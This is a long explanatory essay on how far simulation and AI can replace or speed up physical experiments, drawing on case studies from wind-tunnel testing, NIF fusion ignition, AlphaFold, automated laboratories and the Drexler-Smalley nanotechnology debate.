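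Boeing tested 77 wings in wind tunnels in 1980 to design its 767 airliner. About 25 years later it tested 11 for the 787, and the results matched the predictions from computational fluid dynamics. These counts come from *Testimony of Michael Garrett* (2006), a statement to a Senate subcommittee by Boeing's director of airplane performance. Boeing (2003) gave "more than 50" for the 767 and planned no more than a dozen for the new aircraft. A company engineer quoted in the Council on Competitiveness' *Boeing Catches a Lift with High Performance Computing* (2009) gave about 77 for the 767 and seven for recent models. The number fell by at least three-quarters in all three accounts.

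Wind-tunnel testing fell much less, by about half according to the same engineer. Simulation therefore seems to have replaced tests for choosing among wing designs more than tests for studying the chosen design in detail. Engineers also used it to examine conditions they would never have tested. They could handle six or seven structural load cases for the 707, and thousands by 2009.

Garrett told the senators that Boeing would never eliminate wind tunnels or flight tests, because CFD could not simulate some flight conditions well. These conditions typically involve air that breaks away from the surface in large, unsteady eddies, as when a wing is close to stalling. Noise is even harder to simulate, because the calculation has to include short sound waves, the landing gear and a running engine. Garrett thought a solution was probably decades away. Boeing (2014) ran wind tunnel tests for the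 777X at both low and high speeds, partly to check its CFD predictions. NASA and Boeing have also been testing longer, thinner airliner wings in a tunnel.

Wind tunnel tests also reproduce flight imperfectly. Airflow around a wing depends partly on the Reynolds number, which rises with size, speed and air density. Tunnel tests for the 777 reached Reynolds numbers up to 16 million, and engineers had to extrapolate to the 40 or 50 million of a cruising airliner. For some questions, a good simulation at the full Reynolds number may match the real aircraft's behavior more closely than a test of a small model.

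### The fusion forecast that failed

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Livermore fires 192 laser beams into a metal cylinder about the size of a pencil eraser. The heated cylinder gives off X-rays, which burn away the outside of a tiny capsule and drive the rest inwards. This squeezes the fuel inside, two heavy forms of hydrogen, until their nuclei fuse. Ignition means the fusion releases more energy than the laser delivered to the target.

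Models developed over many years of lower-energy experiments predicted that pulses of 1.8 megajoules would ignite the fuel, according to Laser Focus World's *Will NIF number nuclear fusion among its accomplishments?* That was 15 times the energy of Livermore's previous large laser, Nova, which had delivered 120 kilojoules. Physics Today's *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility’s failure to achieve ignition* (2012) reports that when the ignition campaign ended in September 2012, the researchers were still short of their goal by a factor of about ten.

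The laser, targets and instruments had all worked very well. Crandall (2012), in *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign*, blames the codes, which had predicted that the designs would ignite or at least come close. These are the main shortfalls:

| Quantity | Needed or assumed for ignition | Measured by mid-2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Implosion speed | 370 km per second | Yield dropped sharply above 300, as capsule material mixed with the fuel |
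| Capsule material left when mixing became serious | 0.28 milligrams | 0.40 milligrams |
| Pressure in the compressed fuel | Full value | A third to a half of it |
| Overall score, where 1 means a yield of 1 megajoule | 1 | 0.1 |

The codes also overestimated how strongly the X-rays would drive the capsule. Researchers had to apply a correction of up to 60% to match the measurements. Better data on the capsule material later reduced this to about 20%. Even with such corrections, the best shots produced only a fifth of the predicted yield, according to Physics Today's *NIF ignition milestone remains elusive with 10 months to go*.

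Later simulations explained much of the gap. *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion* (Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues, 2023) reproduces an analysis of a shot from March 2012. A perfectly symmetrical implosion would have produced 3.3 × 10¹⁶ neutrons. Uneven X-rays alone would have cut that by a factor of 8, and the thin membrane that held the capsule in place by a factor of 15. Reis and colleagues put the thickness of such a membrane at 110 nanometres. With every known flaw included, a three-dimensional simulation gave 6 × 10¹⁴ neutrons, and the experiment produced 4.2 × 10¹⁴.

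So the codes contained much of the necessary physics, but the designers had not realized which tiny details to include. Those details were easier to find after the shot failed, because researchers then knew how large an effect they had to explain.

Officials did not think the failure cast doubt on the weapons. Christopher Deeney, who helped run the stewardship programme, conceded that the fusion codes had been wrong but said the laboratories could check the weapons codes against the historic tests. NIF had no earlier ignition shots for such a comparison. Physics Today's *NIF may never ignite, DOE admits* reports that in 2016 the government was still asking whether NIF could ever achieve ignition in its existing form.

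### How later models forecast ignition

The facility made about ten full-scale shots a year, and its designers changed the target as they learned. They reshaped the laser pulse, replaced plastic capsules with diamond ones and then made the capsules larger. In August 2021 a shot released 1.35 megajoules, about 70% of the laser energy. Repeat shots showed that the design was extremely sensitive to small flaws. For the next design, the designers raised the laser energy from 1.9 to 2.05 megajoules, which allowed a slightly thicker capsule.

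Kustowski and colleagues describe how a Livermore team estimated its chances:

1. Choose eight quantities that are hard to observe directly, such as the amount of mixing and the unevenness of the X-rays.
2. Run about 30,000 simulations with different values of these quantities, and train a neural network to imitate the results. The next step needs about a million runs, too many for the full simulation.
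3. Use the network to find which values would explain the measurements from the August 2021 shot and its repeats. The spread of these values shows how much shots of one design vary.
4. Run a few dozen simulations of the new design, retrain the network on them and apply the same spread.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition* gives the new design a 50.2% chance of ignition, compared with 17.3% for the 2021 design. Kustowski and colleagues estimate 48% for the new design and 7% for the 2021 design. In *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning*, Spears, Brandon and colleagues (2025) put the new design's chance before the shot at more than 70%. On 5 December 2022 the target released 3.15 megajoules.

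One success can't show which of these percentages was most accurate, and a forecast of 50% would have been equally consistent with a failure. The predicted yield is stronger evidence, because the team expected two to three times the yield of August 2021 and the shot produced 2.3 times. Kustowski and colleagues add that later shots at the same laser energy also agreed with the model.

Researchers have continued to use simulation to find improvements. A Russian news report, *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026), describes a change to the tungsten that shields the fuel from early heating. The tungsten used to sit in a layer with sharp edges, which simulations showed could make the capsule mix with the fuel. Researchers made its concentration rise and fall gradually instead. In two shots, the new capsules produced up to 2.2 times as many neutrons as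 the closest comparable shot with the old design. One of the two shots released 8.6 megajoules, 4.1 times the laser energy that reached the target.

### AlphaFold and the archive behind it

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years, and for some proteins every attempt has failed. AlphaFold 2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence. It looks up related sequences in other organisms. Positions that tend to change together across these sequences are often close together in the folded protein. A neural network combines these clues with patterns it learned from known structures, then places the atoms and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is.

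In a 2020 contest to predict protein structures, organizers gave competitors the sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters had found but not yet published. The typical error of DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 was about 0.1 nanometres, less than the width of an atom, compared with 0.28 for the next best entry. Experiments had determined the structure of about 17% of the amino acids in human proteins, and DeepMind's confident predictions covered 58%.

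Both sides of the debate can cite AlphaFold's success. In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky imagined a superintelligence that solved protein folding as the first step on a disputed route to nanotechnology. Computer scientists had proved that finding the best fold is intractable in the worst case for simplified models, but natural proteins evolved to fold reliably and are not the worst case. AlphaFold's competitors had access to the same public archive, so its advantage came from using the data better.

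People who emphasize experiments point out that AlphaFold could not have been trained without the Protein Data Bank, an archive of protein structures determined by experiment. The archive opened in 1971 with seven structures and held about 170,000 by the time of the contest. At a commonly used estimate of $100,000 each, they would cost about $17 billion to replace. AlphaFold learned from these structures rather than calculating folding from the laws of physics.

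AlphaFold 2 may not have needed the whole archive of protein structures. Ahdritz and colleagues trained OpenFold, an open copy of AlphaFold 2, on only 10,000 protein chains, and it came close to the accuracy of a version trained on the full set. The archive held that many structures by about 2000. A much better reasoner might therefore have learned to predict structures from far fewer experiments, although the large sequence databases and fast computers that AlphaFold also used came later.

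Terwilliger and colleagues (2024) compared AlphaFold's predicted protein structures with X-ray data and concluded that the predictions speed up structural experiments but don't replace them. About a tenth of the most confident predictions had errors large enough to cause mistakes in detailed work such as drug design.

Binding is harder to predict than shape. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind other molecules. Škrinjar and colleagues (2025) tested it and similar models on about 2,600 newer structures of proteins with small molecules attached, and accuracy fell steeply as the cases became less like the training data. Masters and colleagues (2025) altered a protein so that a molecule should no longer bind, but the models often still placed the molecule where it had bound before. Predictions of binding may be improving. Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind,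 reported in February 2026 that its own system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a hard set of unfamiliar cases. Boltz-2, a model from 2025, estimates how strongly a molecule binds, and on some test sets it approaches the accuracy of physical simulations that take about a thousand times as long.

Proteins also change shape, but AlphaFold usually predicts only one shape for each. Microsoft's BioEmu (2025) generates the range of shapes a protein takes, after training on predicted structures, long simulations of moving atoms and measurements of protein stability. It does not show how quickly the protein changes from one shape to another. Predicting function is even harder, because an enzyme's speed can depend on tiny shifts in a few atoms, and a protein's role depends on the cell around it. Researchers still have to measure both the speed and the role.

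Designing new proteins now takes far fewer tests than it did. If each design has the same independent chance *p* of working, then:

tests needed for a 95% chance of at least one success = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

RFdiffusion, a protein design method from 2023, produced proteins that bound their targets in about 19% of attempts, roughly a hundred times the earlier rate. At that rate, a lab would need to test about 15 designs to have a 95% chance of finding one that binds, down from nearly 1,600. BindCraft, published in 2025, averaged 46%, which would reduce the number to 5, though its rate varied widely between targets.

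### How far a model can go beyond its data

In all four cases, simulation worked best close to conditions already measured. NIF offers the most direct comparison, since its codes failed when extrapolated to 15 times the energy of Nova but succeeded when NIF's laser energy later rose by 8%. The codes and instruments also improved in the ten years between those two tests, so the size of the step can't be the whole explanation.

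Engineers often plan physical tests to provide data for simulations. Sandia National Laboratories, for example, used rockets to crash a new nuclear weapons transport truck into a barrier, and will use the data to build a simulation of many other crashes (Lee, 2026, *The US Is Building a New Truck for Nukes*).

There are some apparent exceptions. In 1974 Miller took over a group whose thermonuclear design had failed its test. The group developed, built and tested a completely new design in about four months, and it worked the first time. The failed design used concepts that the available codes could not handle. Miller lists suitable design tools among the reasons for the later success, so the second design was probably new in its arrangement more than in its physics.

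Garrett describes a wing for a military transport that had to use very short runways, with performance nobody had demonstrated before. Simulations based on existing equations for air indicated that actively controlling the airflow would keep it attached to the wing and increase lift, and tests in a NASA wind tunnel confirmed this.

Proteins provide two stronger exceptions. In 2003 Brian Kuhlman, David Baker and colleagues designed Top7, a protein with a fold never seen in nature, and its measured structure matched the design to about 0.12 nanometres. Their software assembled the design partly from short pieces of known proteins. In 2011 researchers at D. E. Shaw Research simulated the motion of every atom in 12 small proteins, which folded into approximately the right shapes. The simulation was not trained on an archive of folded proteins, although its model of the forces between atoms had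 been adjusted to fit other measurements. These proteins fold unusually quickly, and simulating them required a purpose-built computer.

These exceptions suggest that a design can look very different from anything tested and still be predictable if its parts behave in familiar ways and small errors don't grow. A new wing shape in smooth air meets both conditions, but the NIF capsule of 2012 met neither, because it reached higher pressures than earlier lasers had produced and its flaws grew as it imploded.

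## How far experiments themselves can be sped up

Where simulation can't replace physical experiments, the time they take depends on how many are needed, how many can run at once and how long each one lasts, and all three can change.

### Four ways to save time

If a laboratory runs its experiments in equal batches, one after another, then:

time needed = (experiments needed ÷ experiments per batch) × cycle time

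Running 1,000 experiments in batches of 10, with a cycle time of two weeks, takes 200 weeks, or nearly four years. Halving the cycle time, doubling the batch size, or choosing experiments so informative that 500 are enough would each halve the total. Doing all three would cut it to 25 weeks. A laboratory can also measure a faster stand-in for a slow outcome, such as whether a tumour has shrunk after two months instead of how long the patient lives.

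Experimental cycles are easiest to shorten when much of the time is avoidable waiting. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated protein-engineering project that took six months, including shipping delays. The researchers who ran it thought better planning could have cut this to two months, and continuous operation to one or two weeks.

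When a natural process determines how long an experiment takes, the time savings are smaller or less reliable. A metal part that has to survive 10 billion loads would take more than six years to test at 50 loads per second. Ultrasonic machines apply 20,000 per second and finish in six days, but the metal can heat up, and corrosion has less time to act than it would in service. Plant breeders can grow up to six generations of wheat a year under long hours of artificial light, compared with two or three in an ordinary greenhouse. They still have to wait for dry and wet years to learn how a variety yields in each, although planting in many places at once helps.

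Running experiments in parallel fails when each result determines what to test next. Suppose a process has ten steps with four options each, and nobody can judge the options for one step until the previous step works. Testing the steps in order takes ten rounds of four experiments. Doing it in a single round would require testing all 4¹⁰ combinations, or about a million experiments.

A more informative experiment can replace many poor ones, as the halving tests showed, but only if its result provides information about designs nobody has tried.

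Stand-ins fail when they don't track the outcome that matters. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting them to prevent sudden deaths. A large trial then found that 63 of 755 patients on two of these drugs died within about ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. The amount of HIV in a patient's blood, however, turned out to be a good guide to whether a treatment would delay AIDS. Finding out whether a stand-in is reliable usually requires at least one slow experiment. For example, biologists can now estimate a person's age from chemical marks on DNA, but nobody yet knows whether a drug that slows this "clock" also lengthens life.

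### Estimates for biomedical research

Hebenstreit and colleagues collected 20 published estimates of how much AI and automation had sped up research tasks. Most were either below 3-fold or much higher, above 10-fold for physical tasks and above 50-fold for cognitive ones. They estimated from the lower group that current AI could roughly double the speed of both kinds of work, and from the higher group that future AI could make cognitive tasks 100 times faster and physical tasks 25 times faster.

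High speedup figures for physical work often measure how much a laboratory gets done, not how quickly one experiment finishes. One mobile robot ran 688 chemistry experiments in eight days, roughly 40 times faster than a person, who would have needed about half a day for each. The robot handled 16 samples at a time and worked around the clock, but the reactions themselves took just as long. In another estimate, automated laboratories gain a factor of 2 from robotics, 5 to 20 from better choice of experiments, up to 100 from faster processes and 2 to 3 from continuous running. The highest of these figures multiply to 12,000, but the estimated total speedup is only 10 to 100 times.

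Hebenstreit and colleagues applied their factors to an imaginary three-year project with 24 months of cognitive work, 9 months of physical work that AI could speed up and 3 months of biological processes that it could not. Current AI would cut the project to 19.5 months and future AI to 3.6, a tenfold gain. Biological processes would then take up 3 of the 3.6 months. The result depends heavily on how much of the work is biological. If biological processes took up all 12 months outside the cognitive work, the same future AI would make the project less than three times faster.

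They also asked eight senior biomedical researchers to think about a project each had led, and to rate 12 possible limits on how much advanced AI could have sped it up:

| Limit | Major or crucial | Moderate | Minor or insignificant |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast the scientific community absorbs new tools | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Human ethical judgement | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Biological and physical time limits | 4 | 2 | 2 |
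| Input data | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Adaptation of institutions | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Human accountability | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Empirical validation | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Safety and security | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Managing the volume of data | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Human strategic direction | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Resources and infrastructure | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Coordination between the people involved | 2 | 5 | 1 |

Eight people are too few to rank the limits with confidence, and they disagreed sharply about biology's time limits, which three called crucial and one called insignificant. Their answers probably depended on their projects. One researcher had needed blood samples from 200 people, and another was studying effects three months after a treatment. Seven of the eight thought a 25-fold speed-up of their experiments was too optimistic, and all seven who answered thought the same of a 100-fold speed-up in designing them.

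Some of the lost time came from institutional delays and poor choices of experiment rather than from natural processes. Ethics committees take 50 to 138 days on average to approve a study. One study found that peer review took 17 weeks, although a reviewer spends only about six hours on each round. One of the eight researchers had lost 12 months of laboratory work trying to optimize the wrong thing. Better reasoning might have avoided that work, whereas faster robots would only have shortened it. Hebenstreit and colleagues deliberately left out gains from better reasoning and from replacing experiments with simulation, so their tenfold figure is not an upper limit.

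### Automated laboratories

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments, robots carry them out, and the software uses the results to choose what to try next. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces the idea to two machines, Adam, which tested hypotheses about yeast genes, and Eve, which searched for drugs. The best-known recent example is the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, which makes inorganic powders. Its software proposes recipes, partly by learning from published ones. Robots mix and heat the ingredients, and an X-ray instrument examines the product. When a recipe fails, the software suggests another.

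In 2023 Nathan Szymanski and colleagues reported that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, had made 41 new compounds from a list of 58 targets in 17 days. By learning from failures, the system improved the yield of nine targets, including six it had at first failed to make. In 2024 a group of chemists including Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave re-examined the data and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. The calculations used to choose the targets assumed that each element occupies its own sites in a crystal, but in real crystals elements can share sites, which makes the material disordered. About two-thirds of the supposed discoveries were probably known disordered materials. The robots had sped up the experiments, but the automated analysis of the X-ray data was too unreliable to distinguish these materials from new ones.

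A later project avoided this problem by choosing something easy to measure. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory in Boston run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. They aimed to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with machinery extracted from cells instead of with living cells. The test protein glows green, so a machine can measure the yield from its brightness.

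GPT-5 designed plates that each held 78 different mixtures in four copies. Over six rounds in six months, the laboratory ran more than 580 plates and 36,000 mixtures, including 480 plates of this design. The cost per gram of protein fell to $422, 40% below the previous record of $698, and the yield rose by 27%.

Each mixture usually reacted for 20 hours, so six rounds of reactions could in principle have taken five days. Most of the six months therefore went into other work, such as preparing materials, processing up to 146 plates in a round and fixing problems. The last three rounds took two months in total. Even that was far longer than the reactions required, and a better-organized laboratory could have gone much faster.

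People did a lot of this work. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instructions for the robots, prepared the ingredients and loaded and unloaded the machines. In the first round, copies of the same mixture often gave very different yields, so the staff changed several stock solutions to make the robots' dispensing more accurate. They bought extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested, and after the third round they improved the DNA and the cell extract. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) lists the need for human oversight of protocols and ingredients among the project's limitations.

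It is hard to tell how much GPT-5's reasoning contributed. The largest improvement came in the fourth round, when the model gained access to the internet, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record, but the better DNA and cell extract arrived at the same time. In the early rounds, a second AI model scored GPT-5's proposals before the laboratory ran them, yet the best mixtures came from proposals with both high and low scores. On the other hand, GPT-5 had suggested several of the cheap ingredients behind the previous record before it saw that paper.

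The small plates also stood in for the larger tubes used for the record, where more oxygen reaches the mixture. The plates were useful for discarding bad mixtures but poor at ranking the best ones. Of the six finalists, the one with the lowest yield in plates was the cheapest per gram in tubes, and the one with the highest was fifth cheapest. The green protein was a stand-in for other proteins too. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the finalists on 12 of them, only six reached a yield detectable by a standard laboratory test.

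### Searching data that already exist

AI can save far more time when the observations already exist. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 copies of its Claude model had spent 21 hours searching DNA databases for unusual versions of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. The databases hold billions of gene sequences, and scientists know the function of only a fraction of them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). The copies picked out 3,500 of the enzymes, and Anthropic narrowed these to 20. One copy had found a repeating pattern of DNA, similar to the bacterial system behind CRISPR, beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme.

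Anthropic estimates that the kind of analysis behind the CRISPR-like discovery can take an experienced scientist weeks to months, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. The Claude agents worked for about 20,000 hours in total, many times what the scientist would need, so the search was fast because many agents worked at once. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who used Claude in his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN in October that the discovery was essentially the same as his own unpublished finding. Anthropic says it did not train Claude on users' conversations.

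In early October, nobody yet knew what the new system does. Finding out requires experiments on the molecules themselves, and the 21-hour search did not shorten those experiments.

Protein design has a similar division of labour. Designing a binder, a small protein that attaches tightly to a chosen target, used to take months per target. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* describes a 48-hour session in which Claude could use up to 12,500 hours of computing on advanced chips, equivalent to running about 260 chips for the whole session. Two outside laboratories then had to test the designs.

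### Work at the bench

For *Beyond the Desk*, Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 scientists about the physical side of their work. One neuroscientist's experiments begin with six months of acquiring and training rats and three months of building tiny brain sensors by hand. The surgery to implant a sensor usually takes about eight hours, and one operation on several brain regions took closer to 16. If the rat dies, those months are lost, so the neuroscientist was reluctant to rely on AI advice that might be wrong. Researchers who make fuel capsules for laser fusion get few chances to use the shared lasers, and one remarked that someone who gets only ten chances can't replace a wasted one.

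Much experimental skill is tacit. A biochemist plans the day around which rooms and machines the next step needs, and a fusion researcher judges from experience whether a measurement is good enough to keep. One company considered automating the placement of fragile lumps of living tissue under a microscope, but decided a person could cope better with small accidents such as a dropped pipette. Some tasks happen only once, so automating them would take more effort than it saved. Hou and colleagues add that laboratory robots are still expensive and inflexible, and that most university laboratories do such work by hand.

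Their sample was small, and most participants were early in their careers. Better robots could solve many of the difficulties they described, and even simple AI could save some time by preventing mistakes. For example, a camera and an alarm could have prevented a mistake the biochemist recalled, in which a colleague left an incubator door open, ruined an experiment and set the laboratory back by weeks.

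### Instruments as the scarce resource

If AI makes ideas and analysis abundant, researchers will have ideas for far more experiments than their laboratories can run. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) gives the example of a search for a material that can survive extreme conditions. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions and use simulations to cut them to 40. The programme picks six to make, but there is only enough instrument time for two. Better ideas would improve the choice of those two without freeing instrument time for more.

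One objection is that capable AI would also make choosing and checking easier, since both involve reasoning. DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, accepts this but replies that no model can supply a measurement nobody has made. This argument, like Kelly's similar one, is weaker where existing data already determine the answer. A more capable AI might also find an easier measurement that answers the same question.

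Another reply is that people, or AI itself, can build more robots and better instruments. DNA sequencing is the strongest precedent. The first human genome took an international project 13 years and nearly $3 billion, and a single machine can now sequence one in about a day for less than $1,000. Engineers found ways to read millions of DNA fragments at once, without making the biology itself faster, and the large market for sequencing made it profitable to keep improving the machines.

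Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, cite sequencing as a success but expect physical testing to remain a bottleneck without major investment. Laboratories would need robots custom-made for their experiments. Particle accelerators and similar facilities take years to build, and some experiments use naturally scarce materials. Drug trials need volunteers, and AI could make them harder to find, because treatments tailored to smaller groups of patients leave fewer people eligible for each trial.

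Robots help most where many experiments use the same kind of sample and the same procedure, as at Ginkgo, where every plate had the same layout. A company can copy such a laboratory once it works, so capacity could grow quickly if robots also built more robots. Even then, somebody would have to supply the motors, sensors, pure chemicals and calibration standards, and write procedures that a machine can follow.

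A new kind of instrument takes longer to get working than another copy of an old one. It may need parts that no supplier can make yet. Extreme ultraviolet lithography, for example, needed mirrors that nobody could measure accurately enough. Its builders also have to test the new instrument on known samples before anyone can trust its readings of unknown ones. AI could shorten the design work and suggest better tests, but people would still have to build and test the instrument repeatedly.

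## Molecular nanotechnology: from paper designs to the first laboratory steps

Supporters of molecular nanotechnology worked out how machines might build products atom by atom long before anyone had an instrument that could make a part for them. Some of their designs are more than thirty years old, and a laboratory in Ottawa has now carried out a few of the chemical reactions such machines would need. The field is therefore a good test of how much designers can learn by calculation and how much they must find out by experiment.

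### Drexler's proposal

In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman suggested that ordinary machines could build smaller machines, which could build still smaller ones, down to the scale of molecules. In *Molecular engineering* (1981), K. Eric Drexler, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed working upwards from molecules instead. He pointed out that living cells already contain molecular motors, cables, pumps and production lines. The ribosome, for example, joins amino acids into proteins in the order that a gene specifies.

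Drexler's plan had two stages. First, people would learn to design new proteins that bacteria could make from artificial genes and that would assemble themselves into machines. Second, those machines would build others from stiffer, more tightly bonded materials by holding reacting molecules in exact positions. Protein machines need water and mild temperatures, but the stiffer ones could work in a vacuum or in extreme heat or cold.

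In 1981 Drexler argued that designing a protein was easier than predicting how a natural one would fold, which chemists could not yet do and which had seemed to rule out design. Natural selection keeps any protein that folds well enough, even if its fold is hard to predict, but an engineer can reject such proteins. A chain of 1,000 amino acids has about 10¹³⁰⁰ possible sequences. Even if only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folded predictably, an engineer would still have 10⁶⁰⁰ to choose from.

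That calculation doesn't provide a way to find a good sequence, but Drexler was right that designing a protein would be easier than predicting how natural ones fold. By 1988 chemists had designed a small protein from scratch, and its fold was two to five times as stable as those of typical natural proteins of its size. Accurate structure prediction for most natural proteins came only with AlphaFold 2 in 2020.

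Drexler brought the idea to a wide audience in 1986 with a book since reissued as *Engines of Creation 2.0*. He described "assemblers", molecular devices that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves, and warned that self-copying machines could threaten life on Earth. His far more technical 1992 book, *Nanosystems*, covers how heat shakes small parts, how moving parts waste energy, and how bearings, gears, motors and mechanical computers could work at the molecular scale. The basic operation is mechanosynthesis, making chemical bonds at chosen places by mechanically positioning the reacting molecules.

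Drexler's later designs replace free-roaming assemblers with a factory that would fit on a desk, in which conveyors carry molecular parts and positioning devices join small parts into larger ones. He expected it to be extremely productive, because a part a million times smaller can repeat its motion a million times as often. Supporters also expected much better products. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* mentions materials more than 50 times as strong as steel of the same weight, and a 100-pound Cadillac.

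*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a 2004 book by the nanotechnology researchers Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, describes the simplest assembler Drexler had in mind as having about 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms, and measuring about 100 nanometres across. It could tolerate one error in every 100 million operations. At that rate, if each operation placed one atom, each assembler would be built with an average of 0.2 errors, and about 82% would have none.

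### Designing before the tools exist

Drexler's method is exploratory engineering, which he also calls theoretical applied science. Robin Hanson's *My Critique Of Drexler* quotes a passage in which Drexler gives Tsiolkovsky's work on rockets as an early example. Exploratory engineers want to know whether any machine of a certain kind could work, while ordinary engineers want a good product that a factory can make soon. An exploratory design can therefore be bulky, slow or wasteful if that makes it easier to analyse. The result is a lower limit on what later engineers could achieve.

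Nobody can test such a design, so its designer relies on wide safety margins. Positioning a tool is a good example. Heat makes every part tremble, and for a tool on a springy arm:

typical displacement = √(*kT* ÷ stiffness of the arm)

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, and *T* is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature, the tip of an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre wanders by about 0.02 nanometres. If the reaction goes wrong when the tip is off by 0.1 nanometres along one axis, about two-thirds of the length of a bond between carbon atoms, it will fail about once in a million attempts. Doubling the stiffness reduces the chance to about four in a trillion. A designer who is unsure of the exact stiffness can therefore make the arm thicker than the calculation requires.

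Extra stiffness protects only against the error the designer anticipated. It would not help, for instance, if the atoms in the tool rearranged themselves. Similarly, the designers of the fusion capsules that failed in 2012 overlooked the effect of a thin membrane.

A sound exploratory design that omits nothing important shows that a kind of machine is compatible with known physics. It doesn't show whether anyone can make the parts, how much they would cost or how long the work would take. In *Nanosystems*, Drexler tried to narrow that gap by working backwards from the finished factory. He asked what simpler system could build it, then what could build that system, until he reached something chemists might make with existing methods.

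Supporters disagree about how close the designs are to practical use. Freitas and Merkle argue in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that people who refuse to think systematically about machines they can't yet build will probably take longer to build them. They considered detailed design work urgent if such machines were to arrive within two decades, by about 2024. *Theoretical Applied Science*, another defence of the method, dismisses hopes for early assemblers as "false optimism" that distracts from the real value of Drexler's work. In *paths pioneers and progress*, the Foresight Institute, which Drexler cofounded, treats the path and timetable as unpredictable because they depend on what people choose to work on.

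### Two routes to a first machine

Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology* describes two ways to start. One is to use biotechnology and chemistry to make molecules that assemble themselves, as Drexler proposed in 1981. The other is to build small structures directly with a scanning probe microscope.

Self-assembly can make billions of copies at once. A ribosome's 50 or so proteins come together in a test tube without anyone placing them. But the products are usually soft and must stay in liquid. The designer also has to make every piece fit its neighbours and nothing else. Chemists have made some simple machines this way. *Site-to-site peptide transport on a molecular platform using a small-molecule robotic arm* (2020) describes a molecule that moves a short chain of amino acids from one place to another.

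A probe microscope gives much more direct control, but it usually works on one site at a time. Gerd Binnig and Heinrich Rohrer built the first scanning tunnelling microscope (STM) at IBM in Zurich in 1981, the year of Drexler's paper. It holds a sharp metal tip about a nanometre from a surface and applies a voltage, so that electrons leak across the gap. The current falls roughly tenfold for every extra 0.1 nanometres of distance, which makes the microscope sensitive enough to map single atoms. By 1990 IBM researchers had arranged xenon atoms on nickel with an STM, and within a few years others had used an STM's electrons to knock chosen hydrogen atoms off silicon.

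### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The best-known critic of Drexler's proposal was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering carbon molecules called fullerenes. In his 2001 Scientific American article *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, he wrote that Drexler's tiny robots would "never" arrive. The chemical bonds at any spot depend on the exact positions of all the nearby atoms, so Smalley thought that a robot placing one atom would have to control the others too. It would need an arm for each of them, but the arms are themselves made of atoms and could not all fit into a space one nanometre across. He called this the fat fingers problem. He also described a sticky fingers problem, in which an atom would often bond to the arm carrying it, so the arm could not release it in the right place.

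*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) contains four letters in which the two men argue about whether such machines could work. Drexler wrote that he had never proposed the atom-holding fingers Smalley described. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, whose bonds keep their atoms in place. Enzymes and ribosomes already do precise chemistry without holding each atom separately.

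Smalley replied that enzymes need water, and that chemistry in water can't make silicon, steel or most of the other materials modern technology depends on. He asked what equally precise chemistry without water, if any, Drexler had in mind. Drexler answered that his factory would contain no enzymes. Chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without them, and a machine that controlled where molecules met could prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. If a reaction still went wrong, the designer could change the positions, the molecules or the neighbouring groups of atoms, or choose a different product.

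In his last letter, Smalley compared this to trying to make a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. He agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. He suspected that only "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

Smalley's argument about fingers does not refute Drexler's proposal, since enzymes show that a machine can direct a reaction without gripping every atom. Smalley also overstated the need for water, because chemists had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in other liquids. His doubt about how many reactions would work was much stronger. Drexler could cite calculations and similar reactions in ordinary chemistry, but in 2003 neither man could cite a laboratory that had tried many reactions of the kind Drexler proposed and counted how often they worked.

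Researchers later found that a flat surface can partly substitute for the fingers. *Constructing covalent organic nanoarchitectures molecule by molecule via scanning probe manipulation* (2021) explains that such a surface can align reacting molecules by confining them to two dimensions. This helps chemists build flat structures, but a machine also needs three-dimensional parts.

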